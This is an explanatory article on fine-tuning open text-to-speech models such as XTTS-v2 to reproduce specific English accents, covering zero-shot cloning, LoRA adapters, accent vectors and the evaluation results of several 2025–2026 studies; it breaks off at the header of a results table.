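# Fine-tuning open text-to-speech models for a specific accent: data, consent and misuse

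## How a speech model copies a voice and loses the accent

A text-to-speech model is a program that turns written text into spoken audio. Recent ones can also imitate a particular person from a few seconds of recorded speech, called the reference clip. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the model gets no further training on the new voice. Several of these models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model at home. People with a good graphics card can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on recordings they choose. One reason to do this is to get an accent that the model does not produce by itself. This requires recordings of people who have the accent, so their consent is needed. The fine-tuned model can be used to impersonate a speaker as easily as to read out a lesson.

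In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Audio / Text-to-Speech(xtts-v2)*, a user described building an AI tutor that was meant to speak like a British English teacher. The tutor used XTTS-v2, an open-weight model from the company Coqui, and the user had about 75 clean clips of the teacher. With several of these as reference clips and the language set to "en", the output often sounded American, and some long sentences repeated or got stuck. The user asked whether a code such as "en-gb" existed, how much reference audio would hold the accent, and whether a small fine-tune would do better. Someone replied that another model might be easier for a person particular about accents. The user never trained the model on the 75 clips, so this was a failure of zero-shot cloning, and whether fine-tuning would have worked better remains unknown.

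### Accent, dialect and timbre

A teacher from southern England reading the sentence "Fill the bath with water" would probably say "bath" with the vowel of "father", pronounce a clear t in "water" and drop the r at the end. Most Americans would say "bath" with the vowel of "cat", turn the t of "water" into a quick tap close to a d, and keep the r. These are differences of accent, as are differences of rhythm and melody. An American might also say "tub" instead of "bath", which is a difference of dialect. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes accent as a pattern of pronunciation, and dialect as also including grammar and vocabulary.

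If the teacher put on an American accent, colleagues in the next room would still know who was talking, because the timbre would stay the same. The forum user had apparently ended up with the teacher's timbre and somebody else's pronunciation.

### One sentence through XTTS

*XTTS* (Casanova, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind the forum user's model. The model first takes in the text, which a tokeniser splits into pieces of spelling from a fixed list of 6,681, with a language token in front. "Bath" produces the same pieces whether the voice is meant to be from London or Texas. English has only one language token, so the "en-gb" the user hoped for does not exist.

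The program processes the reference clip separately. It converts the clip into a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and a small network condenses this into 32 lists of 1,024 numbers. A longer clip may improve the numbers, but the network always produces 32 lists.

A transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots, then takes the text tokens and the 32 lists and predicts audio codes one after another. Each code stands for about a twentieth of a second of sound and is one of 1,024 possibilities, so it carries 10 bits. At 21.53 codes a second, a second of speech is compressed to only about 215 bits, and "Fill the bath with water" becomes about 43 codes if it takes two seconds to say. Casanova and colleagues found that audio rebuilt directly from the codes had pronunciation faults. Their decoder, the network that makes the final sound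 wave, therefore uses the transformer's internal values at each step. It also receives a speaker embedding, a list of numbers from a speaker-recognition network that summarises whose voice it is.

### Why the timbre comes through more easily

The decoder receives the speaker embedding at every stage. During training, a "speaker consistency loss" also penalised output that differed from the real speaker's voice. Casanova and colleagues describe no corresponding loss for accent. Whether "bath" gets the long or the short vowel depends mostly on the transformer's predictions, which depend on the 32 lists and on the links between spelling and sound that the model learned in training.

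The English training speech came to 14,513 hours. About 2,350 hours came from the public collections LibriTTS-R and LibriLight, and the rest, about 84%, from an internal collection of mostly audiobook-like speech. Casanova and colleagues give no breakdown by accent. If most of the narrators were American, "bath" usually had a short vowel in the speech paired with the English token, and a few seconds of a British teacher's speech have to outweigh thousands of hours of American speech. Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS*, note that American and British accents dominate the common training sets, and that XTTS-v2 with the English token tends towards US or English accents. The model could therefore produce a British accent, but the user's clips did not reliably make it do so.

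This explanation is inferred from the design, but the measurements fit it fairly well. In *Accent Vector*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) gave XTTS-v2 reference clips from speakers with an England accent, generated speech from about 4,800 transcripts, and ran an accent classifier over the output. On average, the classifier gave "England" a probability of only 23.3%. Michel and colleagues had 26 people listen to clones of their own voices from two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. All five British participants said the Speechify clone had flattened their accent or given them the wrong one. ElevenLabs drew fewer such complaints, though some participants thought it exaggerated their accent.

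Speech researchers call the fault "accent hallucination". In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) recorded two Scottish and two Australian speakers, cloned them with the models MaskGCT and F5-TTS, and asked listeners from the same regions to rate likeness of voice and likeness of accent separately. Listeners rated accent below voice in seven of the eight combinations of speaker and model, though the gap was never more than half a point. The speaker's region made a bigger difference, with accent ratings of 2.8 to 3.2 for the Australian clones and 2.0 to 2.5 for the Scottish ones. The Scottish clones also scored lower on voice, perhaps because the models copied those voices less well, or perhaps because listeners who hear a wrong accent also rate the voice as less alike. The two ratings rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect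 agreement), even though listeners were told to judge them independently.

*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) gives some reason for caution about the claim that cloning loses the accent. It tested 15 cloning models on speakers with ten English accents. Twelve scored lower on accent than on voice, but so did genuine recordings of the same speakers (4.68 for accent and 4.76 for voice, out of 5). A gap of a tenth of a point therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the accent. XTTS was one of the three exceptions, with 3.75 for accent and 3.69 for voice. However, 19 of the 25 listeners were American and may not notice when a Scottish vowel is lost.

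Accent can also come through when it is unwanted. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) addresses dubbing, where the accent of the reference clip leaks into speech in another language. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) reports that zero-shot models can capture timbre and accent together, and that the hard part is controlling the accent by itself. Cloning therefore does not always strip the accent. How much survives depends on the model, the accent, and how far the accent is from most of the training speech.

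### A better clip, phonetic spelling, or more training

The easiest remedy to try is a better reference clip, but it looks weak with XTTS-v2. The forum user had already tried several clean clips, and the 23.3% in *Accent Vector* came from genuine England-accented references. A clean recording that contains words like "bath" and "water" probably still carries more evidence of the accent than one without them.

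Another approach is to change the text. A user can type "bahth" for "bath", which may produce the right vowel. Some models accept phonetic symbols, which specify pronunciation much more exactly. Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis*, tested this on Kokoro, a small model that takes phonetic symbols and a choice of preset voices. They wrote rules that turn American pronunciation into British for the t of "water", the r of "car" and the vowels of words such as "bath" and "goat". With an American preset voice, the rules raised the classifier's probability for British from 3.8% to 17.3%. With a British voice, they raised it from 67.8% to 78.4%, and most of the effect came from the vowel rules.

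Those figures also show how strongly the voice setting affects pronunciation. Lertpetchpun and colleagues ran a program that transcribes speech sounds on the output and counted the British substitutions the output still needed. With the American voice, the count was 83% of the number they had originally specified, and with the British voice it was 63%. Some of this will be transcription error, but much of the British spelling evidently came out American again.

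Substituting sounds does not change rhythm either. In *Training-free L2-Accented Speech Generation* (2026), Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues used a similar method to make Indian English with Kokoro. The classifier scored the intended accent at 86.4% when they forced American timing on the sounds, and at 93.1% when they let the model set its own timing.

Fine-tuning changes the learned links between spelling and sound. *Fine-tuning a 🐸 TTS model*, an older guide to Coqui's software, says reasonable results need "only a couple of hours" of speech, compared with almost 24 hours in the collection behind most of the toolkit's English models at the time. It also warns that good results are not certain. The amount needed depends on the purpose. Casanova and colleagues fine-tuned XTTS on about 10 minutes of speech for each of eight distinctive voices, and speaker similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.72.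 That gain is in timbre, so it doesn't show how much speech an accent needs.

Fine-tuning and zero-shot cloning also work in combination. *Singlish, Can or Not?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 were fine-tuned on 50 speakers of Singapore English and then had to clone the voices of 42 others, each from one clip of about eight seconds. The training is meant to supply the accent and the clip the voice. This is more useful than a model trained on one person for a tutor that may later need a second teacher's voice.

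### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A matrix W with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns turns a list of 1,024 numbers into another list of the same length. It has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 parameters. In full fine-tuning, the training program compares the model's predicted codes with the codes of the real recording and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for thousands of steps.

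Fine-tuning takes extra memory because the program must store the corrections as well as the parameters. Adam, a common training algorithm, also stores two running averages for each parameter it adjusts. A model trained on a small set of recordings may also memorise its few speakers or lose abilities it had before. The 🐸TTS guide suggests a smaller learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, to protect what the model has already learned.

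LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and learns a correction to add to it. The layer then uses

W + BA

where A has 16 rows and 1,024 columns, and B has 1,024 rows and 16 columns. A squeezes the incoming list of 1,024 numbers down to 16, and B spreads those 16 back out to 1,024. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add up entry by entry. But A and B have only 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 parameters each. Together that makes 32,768, or one thirty-second of the original matrix.

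The number 16 is the rank, which means that BA can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, however many recordings there are. This may well be enough for an accent, since many of the changes are systematic, such as the same vowel moving in the same way in hundreds of words. B normally starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. Removing the adapter later restores that model.

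In *Accent Vector*, Lertpetchpun and colleagues put rank-16 adapters on all the linear layers of XTTS-v2's transformer. This cut the trainable parameters from 378 million to about 8 million, roughly 2%. The frozen parameters still take up memory because the model needs them to produce speech, but training doesn't have to store corrections for them.

### What the measures miss

Published experiments mostly rely on four metrics to judge whether fine-tuning worked, and all four can be misleading for accents.

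Word error rate is a rough test of intelligibility. A speech recogniser, often OpenAI's Whisper, transcribes the synthetic speech, and a program adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words in the original text. If Whisper gets one word wrong in a five-word sentence, the rate is 20%. Recognisers make more errors on accents that are less common in their training data. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues applied Spanish pronunciation rules to an American Kokoro voice, Whisper's word error rate rose from 3.4% to 24.9%. One of the rules turns "think" into "sink", so a transcript that says "sink" is counted as wrong even though the researchers intended that pronunciation. They attribute the rise to the recogniser and note that predicted naturalness did not change. But speech can sound natural and still be hard to understand, so some of the rise may reflect a real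 loss of intelligibility.

Speech recognisers also have higher error rates on some accents when the speaker is human. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) reports an error rate of 3.64% for Whisper large-v3 on a baseline set and higher rates on speakers from north-east and south-east Scotland, though differences in transcription style may explain part of the gap. A British educator told Michel and colleagues that captioning software wrote down things they "absolutely definitely did not say". *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that changes in the speed of speech affect Whisper's errors and human understanding differently. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 did better than native listeners in most kinds of noise. These differences are a problem for accent work because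 a clone can improve its word error rate by sliding back towards an American accent.

Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two speaker embeddings, so 1 means that they point the same way. The value depends heavily on the network that computes the embeddings and on the test clips. XTTS and XTTS-v2 have scored 0.61, 0.64 and 0.81 in three English tests, so scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one experiment. Even there, the measure works better for ranking models than for judging a single clip. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 with listeners' voice ratings when they averaged over each system, and 0.39 for individual clips.

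Speaker embeddings can also miss a softened accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial services to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners found that the accented speakers' clones resembled the originals less than the standard speakers' clones did, but were easier to understand than the originals. Speaker embeddings showed no such difference between the groups after Yang and colleagues accounted for how much each person's own recordings vary. A weakened accent would explain all these results, but the two groups came from different collections of recordings, which may account for some of the effect.

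An accent-classifier score is the probability that a program assigns to the intended accent. The score depends on the labels the classifier can choose from and the recordings it was trained on, so the 23.3% for XTTS-v2 does not mean that the speech was 23% English, and percentages from different classifiers are not comparable. People often recognize the intended accent better than the classifier does. For Hindi-accented English from the fine-tuned XTTS-v2, the classifier's average probability was 24.2%, while 16 listeners choosing from seven accents picked the right one 78% of the time.

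An opinion score is a rating of speech from 1 to 5, given either by listeners or by a program that predicts their ratings. UTMOS, a widely used predictor, gave Kokoro's American voice 4.4 and its British voice 3.7 in tests by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, who suspect that it was trained on too much American speech. Most opinion scores also rate naturalness rather than accent, so a model can score well with an American voice when the user wanted a British one. When listeners do rate accent, their own accents can also affect the scores. Huang and colleagues had people compare genuine recordings of the same speaker, and listeners who shared the speaker's accent rated the accent match at 4.83, compared with 4.65 from everyone else.

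## Training one model on twelve crowd-sourced accents

In August 2025, Li Xinyuan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published an experiment that added accent settings to XTTS-v2, which has none of its own. They fine-tuned the model on Common Voice, a collection of recordings in which volunteers read sentences aloud and release the audio for others to use. Their model covers twelve accents: England, Scotland, Wales, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia, India, the Philippines, Malaysia, Germany and Africa, which is treated as a single accent.

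Li Xinyuan and colleagues changed little in the model apart from replacing the language token with an accent token. The transformer represents each token as a list of numbers that training can adjust. Every Scottish recording came with the Scottish token, so training should link that token to the pronunciation those recordings share. A user can then combine the Scottish token with a reference clip of someone who isn't Scottish. The token no longer selects a language, and the researchers did not measure whether the model can still produce speech in languages other than English.

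Common Voice has far more American speech than Scottish, so the smaller accents were repeated until each accent made up an equal share of every training batch. For the main model, one pass through the 222.7 hours of American speech therefore means about 148 passes through the 1.5 hours of Scottish speech. This stops the American recordings from dominating but also makes it easier for the model to memorise the few Scottish ones.

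### Checking the accent labels

Common Voice contributors can state their accent but don't have to, and most English contributors gave none, according to *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022). The labels that exist are unreliable. Li Xinyuan and colleagues mention non-native speakers who describe their accent as American or south-eastern English. Such a label isn't necessarily a mistake. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) describes accent differences as an issue of identity as much as phonetics, and someone who has lived in London for twenty years may reasonably call their accent English. These labels are still a problem for training, because they make the England token stand for a mixture of accents.

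Li Xinyuan and colleagues checked the labels with a program that estimates where a speaker comes from. *Where are you from?* (Foley, Wiesner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program was trained on about 3,750 hours of speech from radio stations around the world. An FM signal travels only about 70 kilometres, so Foley and colleagues assumed that the people on a station speak roughly like the people who live near it. The program outputs a point on the globe, and training reduces the distance between that point and the station. Li Xinyuan and colleagues drew a box on the map for each accent and kept a recording only if the program placed it in the box for its labelled accent.

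This removed most of the British and Irish speech. England went from 133.8 hours to 35.2, Scotland from 23.0 to 1.5, and Ireland from 23.8 to 0.8. India went only from 130.7 to 113.1.

Some of the lost speech probably had the wrong label, but it is unlikely that more than nine-tenths of the self-described Scottish speech did. The program is too imprecise to locate accents within Britain. Its best version had an average error of 627 kilometres in a test on eleven languages, and London and Edinburgh are only about 530 kilometres apart. Foley and colleagues point out that English is on the radio almost everywhere, which probably makes it harder to place. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues had the program assign accents without the contributors' labels, it was right for only 9.4% of the speech it placed in Scotland, compared with 88.8% for India.

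The speaker counts also support this. Before filtering, the data included 109 Scottish speakers, who had recorded nearly 13 minutes each on average. Afterwards it included 73, with an average of about 74 seconds each. The filter therefore kept two-thirds of the speakers but only a fifteenth of the speech. The 36 excluded speakers may have included a few who recorded far more than the rest. If not, the filter must have rejected most of what the remaining speakers recorded, although their accents presumably did not change from one sentence to the next.

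### Too few speakers for an accent

Many hours of audio can come from very few people. Three speakers supplied all 95.9 hours of German-accented English before filtering, and only 0.9 hours from one speaker remained afterwards. Ireland had 17 speakers left, while the United States had 4,335.

If one person made every recording with the German token, the model always receives that token together with information about the same voice. It can then attach the accent to either one without increasing its training error. The problem appears only when a user combines the token with someone else's reference clip. The output may take on some of the original speaker's timbre, or the accent may fade because the original voice is missing. This is much less likely with 73 Scottish speakers, because their voices differ and the accent is most of what they have in common.

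*AccentBox* (Zhong, Richmond and colleagues, 2024) measured the same confusion in an accent classifier. The classifier was right for 96% of recordings when the speaker also appeared in its training data, but for only 43% when the speaker was new. It had evidently learned which voices went with which accents. Several changes, including a training penalty for retaining information about the speaker, produced an improved classifier, GenAID, which was right for 62% of recordings of familiar speakers and 56% of recordings of new ones.

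Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried to solve the problem by converting each recording to the voice of a randomly chosen audiobook reader, so that the model would be trained on each accent in many voices. They used kNN-VC, a method that Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023) introduced in *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*. A network turns every 20 milliseconds of the original recording and of the reader's speech into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for similar speech sounds. The program then replaces each list from the original with the average of the four closest lists from the reader, and another network turns the result back into sound.

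The conversion keeps the timing of the original, and with it much of the accent's rhythm, but it may not keep the pronunciation. If a Scottish speaker rolls the r in "car" and the audiobook reader never rolls an r, the closest available slice will be some other kind of r. *Training-Free Voice Conversion with Factorized Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that in conversion between languages, kNN-VC tends to bring in pronunciation from the second speaker's language. *Adaptive and High-Fidelity Matching Algorithm for Retrieval-Based Accent Conversion* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of matching to change accents on purpose, drawing the slices from people who have the desired accent. However, it matches on a later layer of the network, which mainly represents what the speaker is saying.

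Most of the accent seems to survive voice conversion. In *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) applied kNN-VC to recordings in 13 accents. GenAID correctly identified the accent in 50% of the converted recordings, compared with 56% of the originals.

In an older experiment at Amazon, Tinchev, Czarnowska and colleagues (2023) used voice conversion to give a British speaker's voice an Irish accent. As described in *Modelling low-resource accents without accent-specific TTS frontend*, they converted 2,000 sentences by an Irish speaker to the British voice, then trained a text-to-speech model on these and other recordings. Irish listeners rated the resulting accent at 74 out of 100 for similarity to an Irish recording, compared with 12 for ordinary British speech. In a second test, the accent scored 61 for similarity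 to the speaker whose sentences they had converted and between 41 and 50 for similarity to three other Irish speakers. Most of this difference may come from the choice of speakers rather than from the model learning one person's accent, because two rival models meant to produce a general Irish accent showed almost the same drop.

### What local listeners heard

Li Xinyuan and colleagues had listeners rate six of the twelve accents, recruiting 15 people from the relevant country or region for each. Each person rated 30 real Common Voice recordings, and 30 synthetic versions of the same sentences from each system (20 for the Filipino accent). They gave one score from 1 to 5 for naturalness and another for how closely the accent matched the way local people speak English. The six accents did not include England's, so no listener judged whether the model could produce the accent of the forum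 user's British teacher.

The table gives the accent scores. "After training" refers to the main model, trained on filtered and voice-converted recordings. A dash means listeners did not rate that system. CosyVoice 2 is an open-weight cloning model that received no further training. AccentBox is the speech model that Zhong, Richmond and colleagues built around GenAID.

| Accent | Hours before filter | Hours after filter | Speakers after filter | XTTS-v2 before training | XTTS-v2 after training | CosyVoice 2 | AccentBox | Real recordings |
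|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 432.5 | 222.7 | 4,335 | 3.61 | 3.42 | 3.70 | 3.63 | 3.43 |
| Indian | 130.7 | 113.1 | 1,171 | – | 3.04 | 3.01 | – | 3.33 |
| Australian | 67.5 | 34.8 | 493 | 2.22 | 3.13 | 2.95 | – | 3.04 |
| Filipino | 7.7 | 2.7 | 55 | 2.66 | 2.98 | – | – | 3.57 |
| Scottish | 23.0 | 1.5 | 73 | – | 3.17 | – | – | 3.54 |
| Irish | 23.8 | 0.8 | 17 | – | 2.63 | 2.09 | 3.03 | 3.49 |

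The clearest gain was for Australian, which rose from 2.22 to 3.13. Most of this came from training on unfiltered labels, which raised the score to 2.92. The filter added another 0.21 while halving the amount of speech. The Filipino score rose from 2.66 to 2.77 without the filter and to 2.98 with it, but each of these scores has a margin of error of about 0.18, so the filter's contribution is uncertain. A third version used only the accents the location program had assigned, and it scored below the filtered version on all three accents where listeners compared them. Its Filipino score of 2.52 was lower than that of the original XTTS-v2.

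Voice conversion brought no clear benefit. For Australian, the model trained on converted recordings scored 3.13, compared with 2.90 for a version trained without them, but a version trained on recordings with a simple pitch shift also scored 3.13. Conversion seemed to lower the scores for the other two accents slightly, from 3.37 to 3.17 for Scottish and from 3.55 to 3.42 for American.

These differences are close to the limit of what the test can detect. Li Xinyuan and colleagues give margins of about 0.11 or 0.12 for each of these scores, roughly what 450 independent ratings (15 listeners × 30 ratings) would give. But the ratings are not independent, because a strict listener tends to give low scores across all 30. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the margins in *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* across listeners for this reason. If Li Xinyuan and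 colleagues did not, the true margins are wider.

Conversion also improved the results on their automatic measure, which combines how often a classifier misses the intended accent with how often it wrongly reports that accent, so lower is better. The average over all accents fell from 0.744 without conversion to 0.571 with it, and the Scottish figure fell from 0.612 to 0.442. However, the classifier relies on GenAID's accent embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between similarity in these embeddings and the accent ratings of Scottish and Australian listeners. The listeners' scores therefore seem the better guide.

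Damage from voice conversion may explain the disagreement. Listeners' accent ratings fell from 3.57 for real Filipino recordings to 3.14 after kNN-VC changed the voices, and from 3.04 to 2.47 for Australian recordings. (The table for this comparison gives 3.59 for the real Australian speech, but three other tables in the paper give 3.04.) A speech model may learn to reproduce such damage, while a classifier can learn to ignore it. Bakari and colleagues found that adding converted recordings to the training data of the GenAID classifier raised its accuracy on new speakers from 56% to 66%.

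### Real recordings as a yardstick

The fine-tuned model scored 3.13 for its Australian accent, higher than the 3.04 for real Australians. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is odd that real Australians scored so low on sounding Australian. The American results are odder, because CosyVoice 2, AccentBox and the original XTTS-v2 all scored higher than real Americans.

Li Xinyuan and colleagues blame the sound quality, since Common Voice recordings are often noisy. Listeners never gave a system a significantly higher score for accent than for naturalness, so a clean synthetic voice could gain on both. The accent labels may also be partly at fault. The researchers used them to choose the real recordings from Common Voice's test set, so some of the "real Australians" may have had another accent.

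A noisy measure makes the fine-tuned model look closer to human speech than it is. It has less effect on comparisons between two synthetic voices, so the rise from 2.22 to 3.13 is better evidence than the model's similar score to real speech. Some of that rise could still come from better sound quality, although the naturalness score rose only from 2.85 to 2.95.

Listeners seem to judge accent better when they have a recording to compare with. In the test by Huang and colleagues, each sample came with a reference recording of the same speaker. The real recordings ranked ninth for naturalness but first for accent, so those listeners could evidently recognise an accent even when the sound was imperfect.

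But even with a reference recording, listeners can miss accent errors. Zhong, Liu and colleagues had Scottish listeners compare an Edinburgh speaker with two candidates: a real Edinburgh recording that had passed through a network that rebuilds the sound, and an XTTS clone with audible accent errors. In the simplest version of the test, listeners showed no preference for the real accent. They chose it 64% of the time when they could read the text, had to highlight the words where they noticed a difference, and had passed a check that they could recognise the accent. A quarter of the listeners failed this check, though all were born and lived in Scotland. Li Xinyuan and colleagues describe no such check or highlighting, so their listeners may have missed some of the models' errors.

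### Untrained rivals and a loss of clarity

Someone who only wants an accented voice could skip the training and give CosyVoice 2 a clip with the right accent. For Indian English, this scored 3.01, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 3.04, even though that model had trained on 113 hours of Indian speech. For Australian, CosyVoice 2 scored 2.95, slightly below the fine-tuned model, but its naturalness score was higher. For Irish, CosyVoice 2 scored only 2.09 and the fine-tuned model 2.63, so even 0.8 hours of Irish speech may have helped. Fine-tuning therefore seems most worthwhile for accents that existing models handle badly, which a quick test with a few clips can identify.

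AccentBox scored higher on Irish than either of them, with 3.03. It was fine-tuned on 3.03 hours of Irish speech from VCTK, which has much cleaner labels than Common Voice. Besides the text and the voice, AccentBox receives GenAID's summary of a recording with the desired accent, so it can respond to finer differences than a choice between twelve tokens allows. Its better score could come from this design, from the cleaner labels, or from having almost four times as much Irish speech. However, its Irish speech sounded less natural than the fine-tuned model's (2.77 against 2.96), and it was worse at copying voices, with a speaker similarity of 0.66 against 0.84.

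Zhong, Richmond and colleagues report that AccentBox's fine-tuning data included 8.03 hours of American speech. Its American score of 3.63 is therefore not evidence that it can produce an accent it was never trained on, although Li Xinyuan and colleagues also treat it as such.

Fine-tuning made XTTS-v2's speech harder for a speech recogniser to transcribe. Whisper's word error rate rose from 8.6% for the original model to 13.1% for the filtered version, 14.0% for the unfiltered version and 18.2% for the version with labels from the location program alone. Speaker similarity rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84, so the model kept its ability to copy a voice.

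Part of the rise in errors could be a side effect of a stronger accent. Zhong, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this effect by cloning Edinburgh speakers with XTTS and then fine-tuning the model on a single American reader. As the Edinburgh accent disappeared, Whisper's error rate fell from 1.7% for the nearly untouched recordings to 1.3% for the XTTS clones and 0.4% after 30,000 steps of American training.

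It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. Whisper's error rate was only 7.1% on the real Common Voice recordings, which have the real accents and a good deal of noise. If the fine-tuned model had only reproduced the accents, Whisper's error rate on its speech should have been close to that. The other six percentage points probably come partly from slurred, skipped or wrong words. This would matter for a language tutor, since learners might copy the mistakes.

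A simpler method has a similar drawback. XTTS-v2 can read English text with its Hindi language token, which gives the speech something of an Indian accent. Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried this with the language token closest to each accent. Similarity to real Indian speech, as measured by GenAID, rose from 0.27 to 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the fine-tuned model. However, the word error rate across all the accents was 23.2%.

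### What the Scottish result shows about small data

The Scottish accent did surprisingly well with only 1.5 hours of speech. The version without voice conversion scored 3.37, compared with 3.54 for real Scottish recordings. This is the best sign in the experiment that a model may need only a small amount of speech to learn an accent.

The listeners did not hear Scottish speech from the original XTTS-v2, so it is unknown how much of that score came from the training. The original model would probably have scored much lower. Its similarity to real Scottish speech, as measured with GenAID, was 0.35, compared with 0.55 after fine-tuning, and Scottish listeners gave low accent ratings to the clones that Zhong and colleagues made with two other models. But neither comparison uses the same scale as the 3.37.

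The 1.5 hours of Scottish speech were also part of a filtered training set of more than 480 hours. The model could learn general things from the full set, such as how Common Voice recordings sound and how to use an accent token, so the Scottish recordings had to supply only what was distinctive about Scottish speech. Fine-tuning XTTS-v2 on 1.5 hours of Scottish speech alone might give a worse result.

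The number of speakers may matter as much as the hours of speech. With voice conversion, the Scottish score was 0.37 below real speech, using about 1.5 hours from 73 speakers. The Filipino score was 0.59 below, with more speech (2.7 hours) but fewer speakers (55). The Irish score was 0.86 below, with about half as much speech as the Scottish and less than a quarter as many speakers. Three accents rated by three different groups of listeners are not enough to confirm that speaker numbers matter this much, and the accents may also differ in how far they are from XTTS-v2's original training speech. A home project that records one Scottish speaker for an hour and a half would match the experiment in hours but not in speakers. That might be enough for a model that only needs to speak in that person's voice, but it would be a poor basis for giving the accent to other voices.

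## A British accent from nine hours of speech

In March 2026, Lertpetchpun and colleagues at the University of Southern California published *Accent Vector*, in which they gave XTTS-v2 a recognisable British accent with 8.9 hours of speech, compared with more than 480 hours in the filtered Johns Hopkins training set. They took the recordings from speakers with an England accent in VCTK, the clean collection that also supplied AccentBox's Irish speech. They left out clips shorter than three seconds and clips that a quality-rating program scored low.

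The rank-16 LoRA adapter has about 8 million parameters. Training it took 60,000 steps and 8 hours on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card. The 8 hours are probably for one adapter, since that works out at about two steps a second. After that, a user can make the accent weaker or stronger without any more training.

### Setting the strength

Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters. Fine-tuning turns the original list, θ_pre, into a new one, θ_ft. The "accent vector" is the difference between them:

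τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

With LoRA there is nothing to subtract, because τ is just the adapter's correction. To produce speech, the program adds τ back after multiplying it by a chosen number α:

θ_accent = θ_pre + ατ

This arithmetic comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which showed that people can scale, add and subtract such differences to change what a model does.

Suppose one parameter is 0.30 in the original model and 0.34 after fine-tuning on British speech, so its entry in τ is 0.04. At α = 0 the parameter stays at 0.30 and the model is the original XTTS-v2. At α = 0.5 it becomes 0.32, and at α = 1 it becomes 0.34, which is the fully fine-tuned model.

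Applying half the change in the parameters may not produce half the change in accent. In a made-up example, a model chooses between only two vowels for "bath" by giving each a score. The short American vowel leads by 3 points in the original model, and the full adapter lowers that lead by 4. The usual formula for converting scores to probabilities gives the long British vowel a probability of 1/(1 + e^lead), which is 5% at α = 0 (a lead of 3), 27% at α = 0.5 (a lead of 1) and 73% at α = 1 (a lead of −1). Half the adapter therefore gives about a third of the effect. The listener would also hear a fully British vowel in about one "bath" out of four, rather than a vowel halfway between the two.

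In a real transformer, even the scores do not change in exact proportion to α, because the signal passes through many layers. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested the arithmetic on image models and found that linearity alone could not fully explain why it works. The sensible way to choose α is therefore to try several values and listen to the results.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so they have no measurement at 0.5 for a single accent. The accent classifier's probability rose steadily with α, from 23.3% for the original model to 56.7% at full strength.

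Annamdevula, Tatawat and colleagues (2026) built such a control another way in *CrossAccent-TTS*. They trained a model that has a separate list of numbers for each language and can blend two lists in any proportion. Similarity to the intended accent rose as they increased its share of the blend. But they trained on about 986 hours of speech before adding the English accents, whereas an accent vector needs only an existing model and a small adapter.

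### Spanish speech labelled as English

The phrase "Without Accented Data" in the full title of *Accent Vector* applies to the experiment's five second-language accents (Spanish, Hindi, French, German and Mandarin) but not to the British accent. The British accent could not be drawn from speech in another language, so it came from 8.9 hours of people speaking English with that accent.

For Spanish-accented English, Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained the adapter on recordings of people from Spain speaking Spanish. During training, the model received the Spanish text, a Spanish reference clip and the language token for English. When they then gave it an English sentence with the same token, it read the sentence with a Spanish accent.

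A likely reason is that the adapter links the English token to Spanish pronunciation. Spanish uses mostly the same letters as English, but its letter i stands for a sound close to "ee", so a model trained on thousands of Spanish sentences may pronounce "big" as something like "beeg". Spelling cannot be the whole explanation, because Hindi normally uses the Devanagari script, which shares no letters with English. The Hindi adapter must also have learned which sounds and rhythms to favor regardless of the text.

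*Prosodically Enhanced Foreign Accent Simulation by Discrete Token-based Resynthesis* (2025) describes an earlier, similar method that converts existing speech and also trains only on native speakers. Both methods help with accents for which few recordings exist, but they still need recordings of people, whose consent matters just as much when the recordings are in Spanish.

The method also works in the other direction. After the model trained on the British recordings with the Spanish token, the classifier's average probability of an England accent in the model's Spanish speech rose from 1.2% to 44.7%. For Mandarin text, it reached only 3.0%. These numbers are rough because the classifier was trained on English speech and applied here to other languages.

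### More hours, mixed results

The table shows all six accents at full strength. "Recording quality" is the average opinion score that UTMOS predicted for the training speech. The last two columns come from 16 listeners, who chose an accent for each sample from seven options and rated the sample's naturalness from 1 to 5.

| Accent | Hours of training speech | Recording quality | Classifier before | Classifier after | Word error rate after | Listeners named it correctly | Naturalness |
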